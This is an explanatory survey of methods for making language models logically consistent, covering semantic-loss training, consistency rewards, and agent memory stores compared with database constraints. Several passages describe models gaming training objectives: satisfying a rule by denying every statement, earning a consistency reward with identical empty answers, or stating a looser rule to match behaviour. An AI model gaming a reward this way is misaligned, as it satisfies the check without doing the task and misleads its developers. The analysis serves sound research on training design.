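Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined a penalty of this kind. Suppose a network gives each of several statements a probability of being true. Draw each statement as true or false at random, using its own probability and ignoring the others. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the result satisfies the rule:

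L(α, p) = −ln Σ { P(x) : x satisfies α }

P(x) = ∏ pᵢ (for each statement i that is true in x) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) (for each that is false in x)

Here α is the rule, x is one way of assigning true and false to the statements, and pᵢ is the network's probability for statement i. If a model gives "a swallow is a bird" a probability of 0.9 and "a swallow is a fish" 0.6, there are four assignments:

| Bird | Fish | Probability | Obeys "not both"? |
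|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | no |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | yes |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |

The rule holds with probability 0.46, so the loss is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. If training lowers the probability of "fish" to 0.1, the rule holds with probability 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.09.

Training could also lower the loss by reducing the probability of "bird", but a small reduction for "fish" lowers the loss 1.5 times as much as an equal reduction for "bird", because the model is more confident about "bird". The penalty therefore tends to reduce the weaker belief, much as BeliefBank's solver gives up the weaker one, and both can pick the wrong belief to change when the model is confidently wrong.

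Two formulas with the same meaning always have the same semantic loss, which is not true of penalties based on fuzzy logic. When the rule is a single statement, the semantic loss is the ordinary training loss for a labelled fact. Developers add it to the loss they already use, multiplied by a weight that sets how much the rule matters. Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier with the rule that every picture has exactly one label, which let it learn from unlabelled pictures too. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) applied the penalty to a system built on a language model and described it, in database terms, as the probability of violating the integrity constraints.

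### Satisfying a rule by denying everything

A model can satisfy the constraint that a swallow is not both a bird and a fish by giving each label a probability of zero. The loss is then zero, even though the model gives the wrong probability for "bird". A model can also satisfy an "if" rule by giving its condition a probability of zero.

*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) closes the loophole by combining the rule with a known fact. For example, the rule might be "if Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in present-day Poland", and a model might give the first part a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. The last column of the table adds the fact that she was born in Warsaw, which permits only the assignment where both statements are true.

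| Model's answers | P(Warsaw) | P(Poland) | Loss, rule alone | Loss, rule and fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Denies Warsaw | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 3.51 |
| Accepts Poland | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

With the rule alone, denying Warsaw is slightly better than accepting Poland. With the fact included, it is much worse.

BeliefBank's backward rules, which infer the animal from features such as a tail, offer another defence. They penalise a model that accepts the tail but denies every listed animal. They don't penalise a model that denies the tail as well, so they still depend on the model accepting some facts. Denying everything does break a rule that exactly one of several statements is true, but the list of statements has to be complete, since "exactly one of bird and fish" is false of a rat. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic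 Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) uses a version that needs no such list, requiring that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

### Fine-tuning on facts and rules

Calanzone and colleagues get the probabilities by asking the model a yes-or-no question about each statement and measuring its probability of answering "yes". They call the trained models LoCo-LMs (logically consistent language models). Most of their data comes from BeliefBank: 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants for training, 12,636 facts about 85 others for testing, and 2,224 rules. In the main test they withheld the 276 training facts that appear only as conclusions of rules, so the model had to learn those from the rules. They started with Macaw-Large, which ConCoRD also used.

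| Training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, but ConCoRD's solver corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Facts only, conclusions withheld | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Facts and rules, conclusions withheld | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Facts only, random 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Facts and rules, random 5% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Facts only, random 75% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Facts and rules, random 75% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

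The score of 0.03 exaggerates how much the rules help, because about 90% of the facts in the data are false and the model trained on facts alone learned to answer "false" to almost everything. When trained on a random 75% of the facts (about 800, roughly as many as in the main test), the model did just as well without rules. The rules helped when labels were scarce or when a whole kind of fact was missing.

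The formula helps explain this. When a rule's condition is known to be true, the rule permits only one assignment, so the semantic loss is the same as ordinary training on two labelled facts, with the rule supplying the second label. Much of the benefit may therefore come from simple deduction, which software could do before training by adding the derived facts to the data. BeliefBank's answer key also favours these models, as it did the solver.

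The tests on Llama 2 7B used several kinds of rule. The last column averages six scores, three of which appear here.

| Llama 2 7B | F1 on facts | Obeys "if" rules | Answers a statement and its negation differently | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Untrained, step-by-step prompt | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Trained on facts only | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
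| Trained on the negation rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Trained on facts and "if" rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Trained on all of these together | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

After training on the "if" rules, the model obeyed them almost perfectly, but it nearly always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. Adding the negation rule corrected most of these contradictions but lowered F1 on facts from 0.98 to 0.75. Adding a constraint to a database never weakens the enforcement of existing ones, but training on a new rule can, because every rule changes the same weights. The combined training also raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.52 to 0.78.

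Some of the improvement carried over to new facts. Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 narrower categories that should inherit those properties. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72. The model also became better at accepting a conclusion when it accepted the condition, but worse at denying the condition when it denied the conclusion, with that score falling from 0.84 to 0.59. Models trained on BeliefBank's "if" rules were also more consistent than the untrained model on EntailmentBank, which contains multi-step science arguments they had never seen.

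Training with the combined rules raised Llama 2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 52.3 to 62.2. Calanzone and colleagues consider its fluency unharmed, and training on facts alone raised perplexity far more, to 116.9. After training, answering is faster because no solver has to run. The BeliefBank test took 2,405 seconds, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD. But the rules have to be correct and known in advance, and the results are sensitive to the prompt's format.

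Treating the statements as independent can also distort what a model learns. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an animal being a bird and 0.5 to it being a fish. The formula counts this as a 25% chance of breaking the rule, even if the model would never label the animal as both. Training then lowers both probabilities without any new evidence about the animal.

### Rules written by language models

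Writing the rules as formulas is slow expert work. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tested 11 open-weight language models on this task, using descriptions in English. They scored each formula by comparing the assignments it permits with those an expert's formula permits. On 18 classification tasks, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged an F1 of 0.79, while Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.04. With detailed descriptions and its best output format, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula equivalent to the expert's on 16 of the 18 tasks. With vaguer descriptions, it wrote 16 usable formulas, nine of which were equivalent to the expert's.

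The researchers then used the formulas to train classifiers. These were small networks for tasks such as recognising images, not language models. With the expert's formula as a semantic loss, the share of predictions that obeyed the rule rose from 6% to 88% on a sushi-ranking task, but only from 11% to 23% on sudoku. Adding a correct rule almost never made a classifier less consistent, but it rarely made one fully consistent.

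A wrong formula does more damage if it is too strict than if it is too loose. On one logic task, Qwen3 8B wrote a formula that permitted only 2% of the valid assignments, excluding most of the correct labels in the training data. Consistency with the expert's rule fell from 66% to 42%. On another task, gpt-oss-120b wrote a formula that permitted 1.75 times as many assignments as it should have, and consistency still rose by 8 points. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns from the labelled examples to avoid the extra assignments. Labels cannot correct for an overly strict formula in the same way, because the formula penalises the classifier for learning them.

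They also tested a stronger form of enforcement, a final layer in the network that removes forbidden assignments much as constrained decoding removes forbidden tokens. Its predictions always obey the formula it is given, even if the formula is wrong, just as a database would enforce a mistaken constraint. With a formula that gpt-oss-120b wrote from a vague description, which again permitted 2% of the valid assignments, F1 on the logic task fell from 0.81 to 0.45. On a driving task, with a formula by Qwen3 8B, every prediction the classifier made broke the expert's rule.

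### Rewarding agreement

Since 2025 several groups have trained models to give consistent answers without writing logical formulas. Most use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to a prompt, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) scores an answer by its similarity to answers to other paraphrases of the question. A model could earn a high score by giving the same empty answer every time, much as a model trained on logical constraints could deny everything. The method also rewards accuracy where correct answers are available. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a reward for informative answers and a term that discourages drift towards generic ones.

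The strongest evidence comes from questions about pictures. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) trained image-reasoning models on questions such as "Is the boy to the left of the cat?" The answer should change if software flips the picture from left to right, and stay the same if it crops the picture without removing the boy or the cat. The software can therefore check whether the model's two answers are related correctly, and reward the model if they are, without having the correct answer to either question. On four tasks (left and right, depth, size and relative distance), models trained this way were nearly as accurate as models trained on the correct answers. The training also carried over between tasks and between indoor and outdoor scenes.

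Consistency can improve accuracy here because the models already tended to be right. Suppose a model answers each version correctly with probability a, independently. The two answers fit together if both are right or both are wrong:

P(consistent) = a² + (1 − a)²

At a = 0.7 this is 0.58, and the model can raise it to 0.82 by becoming more accurate, at a = 0.9. But a model that starts at a = 0.3 can also reach 0.82 by becoming less accurate, at a = 0.1. The reward strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, which fits the researchers' view that the training brings out abilities the models already had.

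The program also makes the reward harder to earn by luck. It samples several answers to each version and pairs them in the way that produces the fewest consistent pairs. With 16 answers to each version, a model that guesses at random would score about 0.14, compared with 0.5 if the answers were paired at random.

A reward for agreement alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when the rules it states predict what it does. A model that says it refuses a kind of request but then complies can earn the reward by refusing or by stating a looser rule, and both changes are repairs in database terms.

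*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge whether a conversation breaks a set of rules. Breaking any one rule breaks the set, so a model's verdict on the whole set should match its verdicts on the individual rules. For Gemma 4 31B, the researchers chose to train the verdict on the whole set to match the individual verdicts, which can substantially reduce the contradictions. They note that training the individual verdicts to match the verdict on the whole set would be equally valid.

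### A penalty and a constraint

A database constraint must hold in every permitted state, whereas a training penalty is averaged over the cases in the training data, so a low average can hide serious violations. Suppose training covers 1,000 instances of a rule and brings the average semantic loss down to 0.05. The model could still break the rule 99% of the time on ten of those instances, at a loss of 4.6 each, if it almost always followed the rule on the other 990. A low loss limits how often the model breaks the rule across the sampled cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule in any single case, and it guarantees nothing about cases or wordings outside the sample.

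A database constraint applies to each new write, but a penalty acts only during training, and nothing checks the model's answers afterward. Later fine-tuning on other data can bring the violations back without any error message.

A layer like the one Bortolotti and colleagues tested comes closer to a database constraint, but it can compare answers only if they are in the same output. In one conversation, a language model may output that Curie was born in Warsaw, and in another that she was born in Paris. The layer would miss this contradiction because each output contains only one of the claims. Training on the rule can at least affect both conversations, because the same weights produce both answers.

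### Whether consistency comes from ordinary training

Perhaps none of this special training is necessary. Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so a model that gets more questions right should contradict itself less. Training text also describes one world, mostly from many angles, and a model may predict that text better by connecting related facts than by learning each one separately. Newer and larger models score higher on paraphrase tests, which supports this view.

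Results on logical rewording are more mixed. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 families of five related questions, written with changes such as double negation and the contrapositive (turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A"). GPT-5.4-mini reached 98.9% accuracy on the base questions but was consistent across all five questions in only 60.3% of families. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, was consistent in 96.9%. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but gave the larger GPT-5.4 no overall gain. Plain rewording caused few failures, so the difficulty was mainly with the logical changes.

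Judging many rules at once is harder still. Liao and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. With two rules, the verdict on the set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations; with all 57, it did so in 40 to 80%. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set. Yet when the models judged every rule and the whole set in a single response, the verdicts almost always agreed. The models could combine verdicts correctly, but they interpreted each rule differently when it appeared among others.

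Developers' training choices affect a model's consistency, as does scale. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asked models to explain why they supported one side of a public controversy and, in a separate prompt, why they supported the other. On a scale where 100 means the same stance both times, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66, GPT-3.5 Turbo 27 and the much newer GPT-5 chat model 19. GLM-4.5-Air scored 7 before its training as a chat assistant and 34 after it. The prompts tell the model which side to take, so a low score partly reflects instruction-following, and a model that refuses both requests scores 100.

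A deeper objection is that nobody has identified an operation inside a language model that determines whether any two statements conflict, as a database can with two stored values. Training could still make a model consistent, since consistent behavior doesn't require an identifiable checking mechanism, and o4-mini was nearly consistent on Gu and Chen's questions. But without a known operation of this kind, developers can't trigger a check on every new belief.

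## Agent memories as external belief stores

When a model's beliefs are stored outside its weights, software can check each new statement and refuse to store it. Training doesn't allow this because it changes the weights in bulk. Many agents now have such a store. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, usually with tools, and it needs a memory because each new conversation starts with an empty context. BeliefBank stored a model's answers to a fixed set of questions about animals and plants. An agent's memory is harder to keep consistent because its statements come from ordinary conversation and concern things that change.

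### From conversation to store

Mem0 is a commercial memory system for agents. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe its original design. Suppose an agent had kept notes for Marie Curie. Its store holds "Marie lives in Warsaw", and in February 1892 she mentions that she moved to Paris the previous November. Mem0 would have handled her message in four steps:

1. A language model reads the message and the reply, together with a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before. It writes down any facts worth keeping, here "Marie lives in Paris".
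2. Software computes an embedding of the new fact and fetches the ten stored memories with the closest embeddings.
3. The model compares the new fact with those ten and chooses to add it, update an old memory, delete an old memory, or do nothing.
4. Software carries out the choice.

When Curie later asks a question, the software looks for memories with embeddings close to the question's and places them in the model's context. Chhikara and colleagues found that this used over 90% fewer tokens than giving the model the whole conversation.

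A database with a rule of one home per person would look up Curie's id and find the Warsaw row every time. Mem0 relied on similarity search to retrieve the Warsaw memory and on the model to detect the conflict. If either step failed, both homes stayed in the store. If both worked, the store no longer had a record that she used to live in Warsaw.

Mem0 dropped this design in April 2026. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and that deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version only adds facts. According to Mem0's migration guide, *Platform*, two conflicting facts now both stay in the store, and the search is supposed to rank the current one higher. In database terms, Mem0 moved conflict resolution from write time to read time.

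In the company's own tests, the score on questions about updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. The same release also changed the search and began storing what the agent had said, so the gain may not come from keeping old facts. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 out of 100 for resolving contradictions in histories of a million tokens, its lowest score in ten categories, and 32.5 in histories of ten million tokens.

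### Two dates for every fact

Zep, another memory system, keeps old facts but gives them an end date. It stores facts as a graph, in which "Marie" and "Warsaw" are nodes and "lives in" is an edge between them. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes how Graphiti, Zep's graph software, tracks two timelines. Valid time is when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the system recorded it. Databases that do this are called bitemporal. With invented recording dates, Curie's move would look like this:

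| Home | True from | True until | Recorded | Record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1890 | – | January 1891 | February 1892 |
| Warsaw | 1890 | November 1891 | February 1892 | – |
| Paris | November 1891 | – | February 1892 | – |

Her present home is in the only row with neither end date filled in. The table also makes it possible to distinguish where she lived at a given time from where the store listed her as living then. In December 1891 she lived in Paris, but the store still listed Warsaw, which would explain why the agent sent a parcel to Warsaw that month. In the design of *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), even a deletion only fills in end dates, so no version disappears.

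*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) mentions two other systems: MemStrata, which replaces old facts using fixed rules, and APEX-MEM, which only adds facts and resolves changes when a question arrives.

Dates record how a conflict was resolved, but the system still has to detect the conflict. Zep uses a language model for this, which takes many tokens. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) cites a measurement of more than 600,000 tokens for Zep to store one conversation from LoCoMo, a benchmark whose conversations average about 26,000 tokens. The measurement comes from Mem0, a competitor of Zep.

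### Why search returns outdated statements

Similarity search finds statements about the right subject, but their embeddings don't show which are still true. "Marie lives in Warsaw" and "Marie lives in Paris" are about equally close to "Where does Marie live?" A newer statement may even be a worse match than an older one. "Marie has rented a garret in the Latin Quarter" implies that she lives in Paris, but it shares few words with the question.

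Similarity search is more likely to rank outdated evidence first when the question mentions the old belief. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined LightMem, a memory system that searches by similarity. When the question asked whether an old belief still held, the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new evidence in 5.2%. When the question mentioned neither, the figures were 25.5% and 20.2%.

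Ranking by date only partly solves the problem. An old record of Curie's birthplace should not rank lower because of its age. People also misremember dates. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "two months ago" about something three months old, which a strict date filter would exclude. SodaMem therefore ranks facts higher when their dates match, without requiring a match, and excludes facts marked as invalid.

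### Conflicts that nobody states

People rarely announce that something they said earlier is no longer true. Chao and colleagues built STALE to test whether systems notice such changes without being told. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan a bicycle commute for that week.

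Some of the conflicts concern a single attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one attribute affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute. A database designer could handle some of this second kind with a trigger, such as one that marks all of Curie's posts as ended when someone records her death. But no designer could foresee every link between an injury and a daily routine.

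The benchmark has 400 scenarios, which human experts checked, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200:

- **A direct question** asks whether the old belief still holds: "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
- **A false premise** takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user supposedly still rides daily.
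- **A practical request** mentions neither the old belief nor the change: "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers for some of the systems. The first four are language models that read the history itself. The memory systems all used GPT-4o mini, including CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues.

| System | Direct: one attribute | Direct: spreading | Premise: one attribute | Premise: spreading | Practical: one attribute | Practical: spreading | Overall |
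|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
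| CUPMem | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the existing models, recognised 92% of outdated beliefs about a single attribute when asked directly, but rejected only 30% of them when the question assumed they were still true. The history was the same in both cases, so the model accepted outdated beliefs despite having the information to reject them. Conflicts that spread beyond one attribute were harder on all three kinds of question.

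Adding a memory system to GPT-4o mini hardly helped, and only LightMem clearly improved on the model alone. The comparison slightly favours the model alone, because it received shortened histories that always included the relevant messages. Chao and colleagues cite Mem0's 2025 paper, so Mem0's score probably reflects its older design, which overwrote memories. The language models date from early 2026 or before, and their successors would probably score higher.

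Some of the labels also depend on judgement. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

When new evidence arrived, the three closest entries in LightMem's memory included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. The system judged that only 3.3% of those outdated entries needed an update, so old and new statements remained stored together. Later searches included the new evidence among the 20 retrieved entries for 77.5% of the direct questions, but LightMem still failed 56.1% of those questions. For questions with false premises, it failed 99.0%.

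Models that read the whole history also seem to postpone the decision. Chao and colleagues measured attention inside two Qwen3.5 models and found little between the new session and the old one, but much more from the question to each session. When the models answered practical requests correctly, they tended to attend more to the new session. The models therefore seem to compare the two statements only when a question calls for it, which would help explain why the wording of the question matters so much.

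### Deciding when the update arrives

CUPMem decides whether old memories still hold when it writes new ones. It files each memory under a slot, such as the user's commute, in a schema that its developers fixed before the test. When a new session arrives, a language model reviews each old memory that the session might affect and either keeps it, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks its slot as unknown. Marking a slot as unknown resembles setting a database column to null when its old value is no longer supported. The system also searches slots that the change could affect indirectly. If the user moves to another city, for example, it checks the commute. When a question arrives, the answering model may rely only on active memories, and the system blocks premises that it has already marked stale.

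With GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain came mostly from direct questions and false premises. On practical requests, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the advice often did not reflect the user's state even when the record of it was correct.

Later work has tested parts of STALE under different conditions. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of agents in which one member leaves and returns after the others have changed the shared plans. Its system, also called TRACE, compares the returning agent's notes with everything that happened while it was away. One pass looks for events that might undermine a note, and a second, stricter check decides whether they do.

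Xiong and colleagues turned STALE's spreading conflicts into episodes of this kind. TRACE scored 52.3% with Qwen3.5-122B, compared with 30.0% for the best alternative in the main comparison; 88.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 70.3%; and 54.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 26.9%. These figures cannot be compared with the 55.2% above, because the episodes leave out conflicts about one attribute and present the history differently. On a smaller set of episodes with the Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about four times as many tokens.

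TRACE brought no consistent gain on Memora, another benchmark, where the history states explicitly which fact replaces which and ordinary updating rules are enough. The extra reasoning helps when the conflict is unstated, which is also where a database constraint helps least. Longer absences made the task harder as well. In the smaller study, TRACE's score fell from 73.3% in the early group of episodes to 43.3% in the late group.

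### Following the dependencies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store the links between memories explicitly and describe their system as a truth maintenance system for agent memory in ordinary language. Suppose "Marie lives in Warsaw" supports "Letters reach Marie at her father's flat", and the agent used that second memory when it decided to send her journals there. News of her move replaces the first memory. PACMI then follows the links and gives each memory one of four states, which raise or lower its rank when somebody asks about the present:

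| State | Meaning | Change in ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support a current answer | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Depends on a fact that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Gives a value that newer evidence has replaced | −0.22 |

The memory of the home in Warsaw becomes superseded, the memory about letters needs verification, and the memory of the decision about the journals becomes only historical. The store keeps the text of all three.

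Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI marks a memory for verification as soon as one supporting memory changes, even if another is enough to support it. Losing any one support also triggers a cascading deletion, but that is more drastic because it removes the memory.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. The questions were about the present or the past, or assumed an outdated fact. The comparison included simplified versions of CUPMem and A-MEM, which links related notes.

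| Method | Present | Outdated premise | Past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Similarity and recency | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Rewriting memories in place | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| CUPMem-style | 0.97 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A-MEM-style | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| PACMI | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers and the A-MEM version made 29. Almost all of the difference came from outdated premises. Accuracy on questions about the past was only 0.42 when memories were rewritten in place, because the new text no longer contained the old value. This is good evidence for closing records instead of overwriting them, and it does not depend on the rest of PACMI.

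The evidence for following dependencies is much weaker. When Wang and colleagues switched off propagation, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the search returned five entries, nearly always including the new evidence. The answering model therefore usually had the information it needed about what had changed, however the other memories were labelled. Propagation might make a bigger difference in a larger store.

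Most importantly, annotators supplied the dependency links, so PACMI did not have to infer that the memory about letters depended on the home in Warsaw. Every case also had the same chain of three memories, so the correct states were the same each time. PACMI's perfect score for finding affected memories therefore shows only that the program follows links correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing links inferred by a language model, as well as links with deliberate errors. Until somebody runs those tests, the results apply to a system that is given the correct links.

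### Whether agent memory is a database problem

Orogat and Mansour (2026) answer "No" to the question in their title, *Is Agent Memory a Database?* They argue that the operations databases offer on single records (create, read, update and delete) each fall short for memory. Creating a record doesn't merge it with what the store already holds, and updating one doesn't revise the facts that depend on it. Records are deleted because of age or lack of space, regardless of their importance, and reading them doesn't record which facts people use. They conclude that correctness is a property of how the whole memory changes over time, which they call its trajectory.

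Their alternative, governed evolving memory, sets six conditions. The table's last column gives a way to meet each one with an ordinary relational database.

| Condition | What it requires | Ordinary database method |
|---|---|---|
| Query soundness | Answers give the latest value unless the question is about the past | Dated rows, and a view that shows only the open ones |
| Transition soundness | Every change obeys the policies, and no old value becomes current again by mistake | Constraints and triggers within a transaction |
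| Dependency consistency | Changing a fact prompts a review of facts that depend on it | A table of dependencies with a trigger |
| Provenance preservation | Revising or forgetting keeps the record of sources | A source column, and rows that software closes but never deletes |
| Bounded active state | The active memory stays within a limit, and archived facts remain recoverable | A scheduled job that archives rows |
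| Adaptation through retrieval | Reading a fact makes the system less likely to archive it | A query that also updates a counter |

Orogat and Mansour anticipate some of these methods. They object that databases with dated versions return old values as if they were current, but a view of the open rows excludes the old values. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, so other queries can use it without handling the dates. Orogat and Mansour also grant that databases can keep derived views up to date, but only along a fixed schema. That is enough for a fact such as Curie's country of birth, but it doesn't help with a link that nobody declared, such as the one between a broken leg and a commute.

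They object that triggers follow references and do not consider content. Yet the policies in their own design have the same form as database triggers, with an event, a condition and an action. In their example, when a field changes, the system should flag every dependent topic for revision, which a trigger on a table of dependencies can also do. In either design, somebody or something must then decide whether the flagged fact is still true, and that takes a judgement about language.

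The last condition seems the least suited to a database, because an ordinary query changes nothing. Orogat and Mansour argue that a trigger which records the reading afterwards doesn't count, since the recording is separate from the query. PostgreSQL, however, can do both in one statement. With a table of facts that has a `reads` column, a program could run:

`UPDATE facts SET reads = reads + 1 WHERE person_id = 1 AND field = 'home' AND closed IS NULL RETURNING value;`

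This returns "Paris" and raises the counter in the same step. This behavior may not be desirable in a memory. A user may mention a serious allergy once and never ask about it, and a system that archives rarely read facts could drop it from active memory. Orogat and Mansour also point out a privacy risk when several customers share a store, because one customer's questions can raise the rank of a topic in another customer's results.

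Their prototype, MemState, also counts against the strong reading of their claim. It runs on Kuzu, an existing graph database, and uses Kuzu's transactions to reject changes that violate a policy. It groups related facts into topics, keeps a history for each field, and distinguishes links that should pass on a change from links that only connect related topics. Orogat and Mansour present it as a test of feasibility and give no accuracy figures. They consider it a workaround and want an engine with these functions built in, which might well be faster and easier to use. They are right that none of the products they survey offers all these functions ready-made. But that is a reason to extend databases, and the six conditions do not show that database methods are the wrong kind of tool.

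Even with all six methods in place, a database would need a person or program to decide that "a garret in the Latin Quarter" concerns the same field as "lives in Warsaw". MemState leaves that decision to a language model, which reads the topics and chooses where to store the new value. If the model chooses the wrong place, both values remain current and no condition detects the error.

### Sources and checks before writing

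Several systems from 2026 require each stored claim to have a source. The record of where a claim came from is its provenance. SodaMem keeps no lasting claim without a link to the passage behind it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further and give memories different types. Their system, MEMIR, separates word-for-word evidence, cues such as names and dates, and claims. Only claims count as facts, and each one must point to at least one piece of evidence:

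∅ ≠ support(claim) ⊆ evidence

Each claim's reference to its evidence is a foreign key that cannot be null, which guarantees that the evidence exists but not that it supports the claim. The language model that writes the claims could misread a passage that it cites correctly.

The types help with questions that draw on scattered remarks. If a user mentions a first screenplay, then a later project, then a recent piece of work, a system that stores loose text may count one screenplay several times. On a version of BEAM with shorter histories, MEMIR averaged 48.3 and the best rival 40.7. For resolving contradictions, the best scores were 32.3 for MEMIR and 20.6 for a rival. MEMIR still failed most of the time, so knowing where two claims came from is often not enough to decide which one to believe.

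Zhu and Wu apply a similar rule to answers. In Agent Zero Memory, every item carries its origin, date and a pointer to its evidence, and an answer may cite only items that the model has opened. If the model can't find suitable items, it should decline to answer. The system scored 95.6% on LongMemEval. Zhu and Wu hold that this design rules out fabrication, but the software can enforce only part of the design. It can check that the model opened a cited item, but deciding whether the item supports the sentence takes a separate judgement.

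A source rule doesn't stop a well-sourced contradiction from entering the store. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, add a check for contradictions. Before their system, MOSAIC, saves a new fact, it fetches similar facts and asks a language model whether any of them conflict. It can then update the old fact, reject the new one, or ask a person. Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure, and MOSAIC detected 66% of them, compared with 14% for the best competing system. A typical error would be a target of 160/100 where the guidelines give 130/80. A range rule on a typed column would catch that example every time, but guidelines contain many statements that don't fit in typed columns.

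The strictest proposal comes from Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. Their framework protects a set of core facts and rejects any update that contradicts them:

accept the update only if (update ∧ core facts) is consistent

They have not tested it, and they recognise the main difficulty. When a user moves house, their new address contradicts the stored one, and a strict gate would reject it. A database avoids this by treating a change of address as an update to a known row. In conversation, a program has to work out whether a conflicting statement is an update or a mistake, and the two can look identical.

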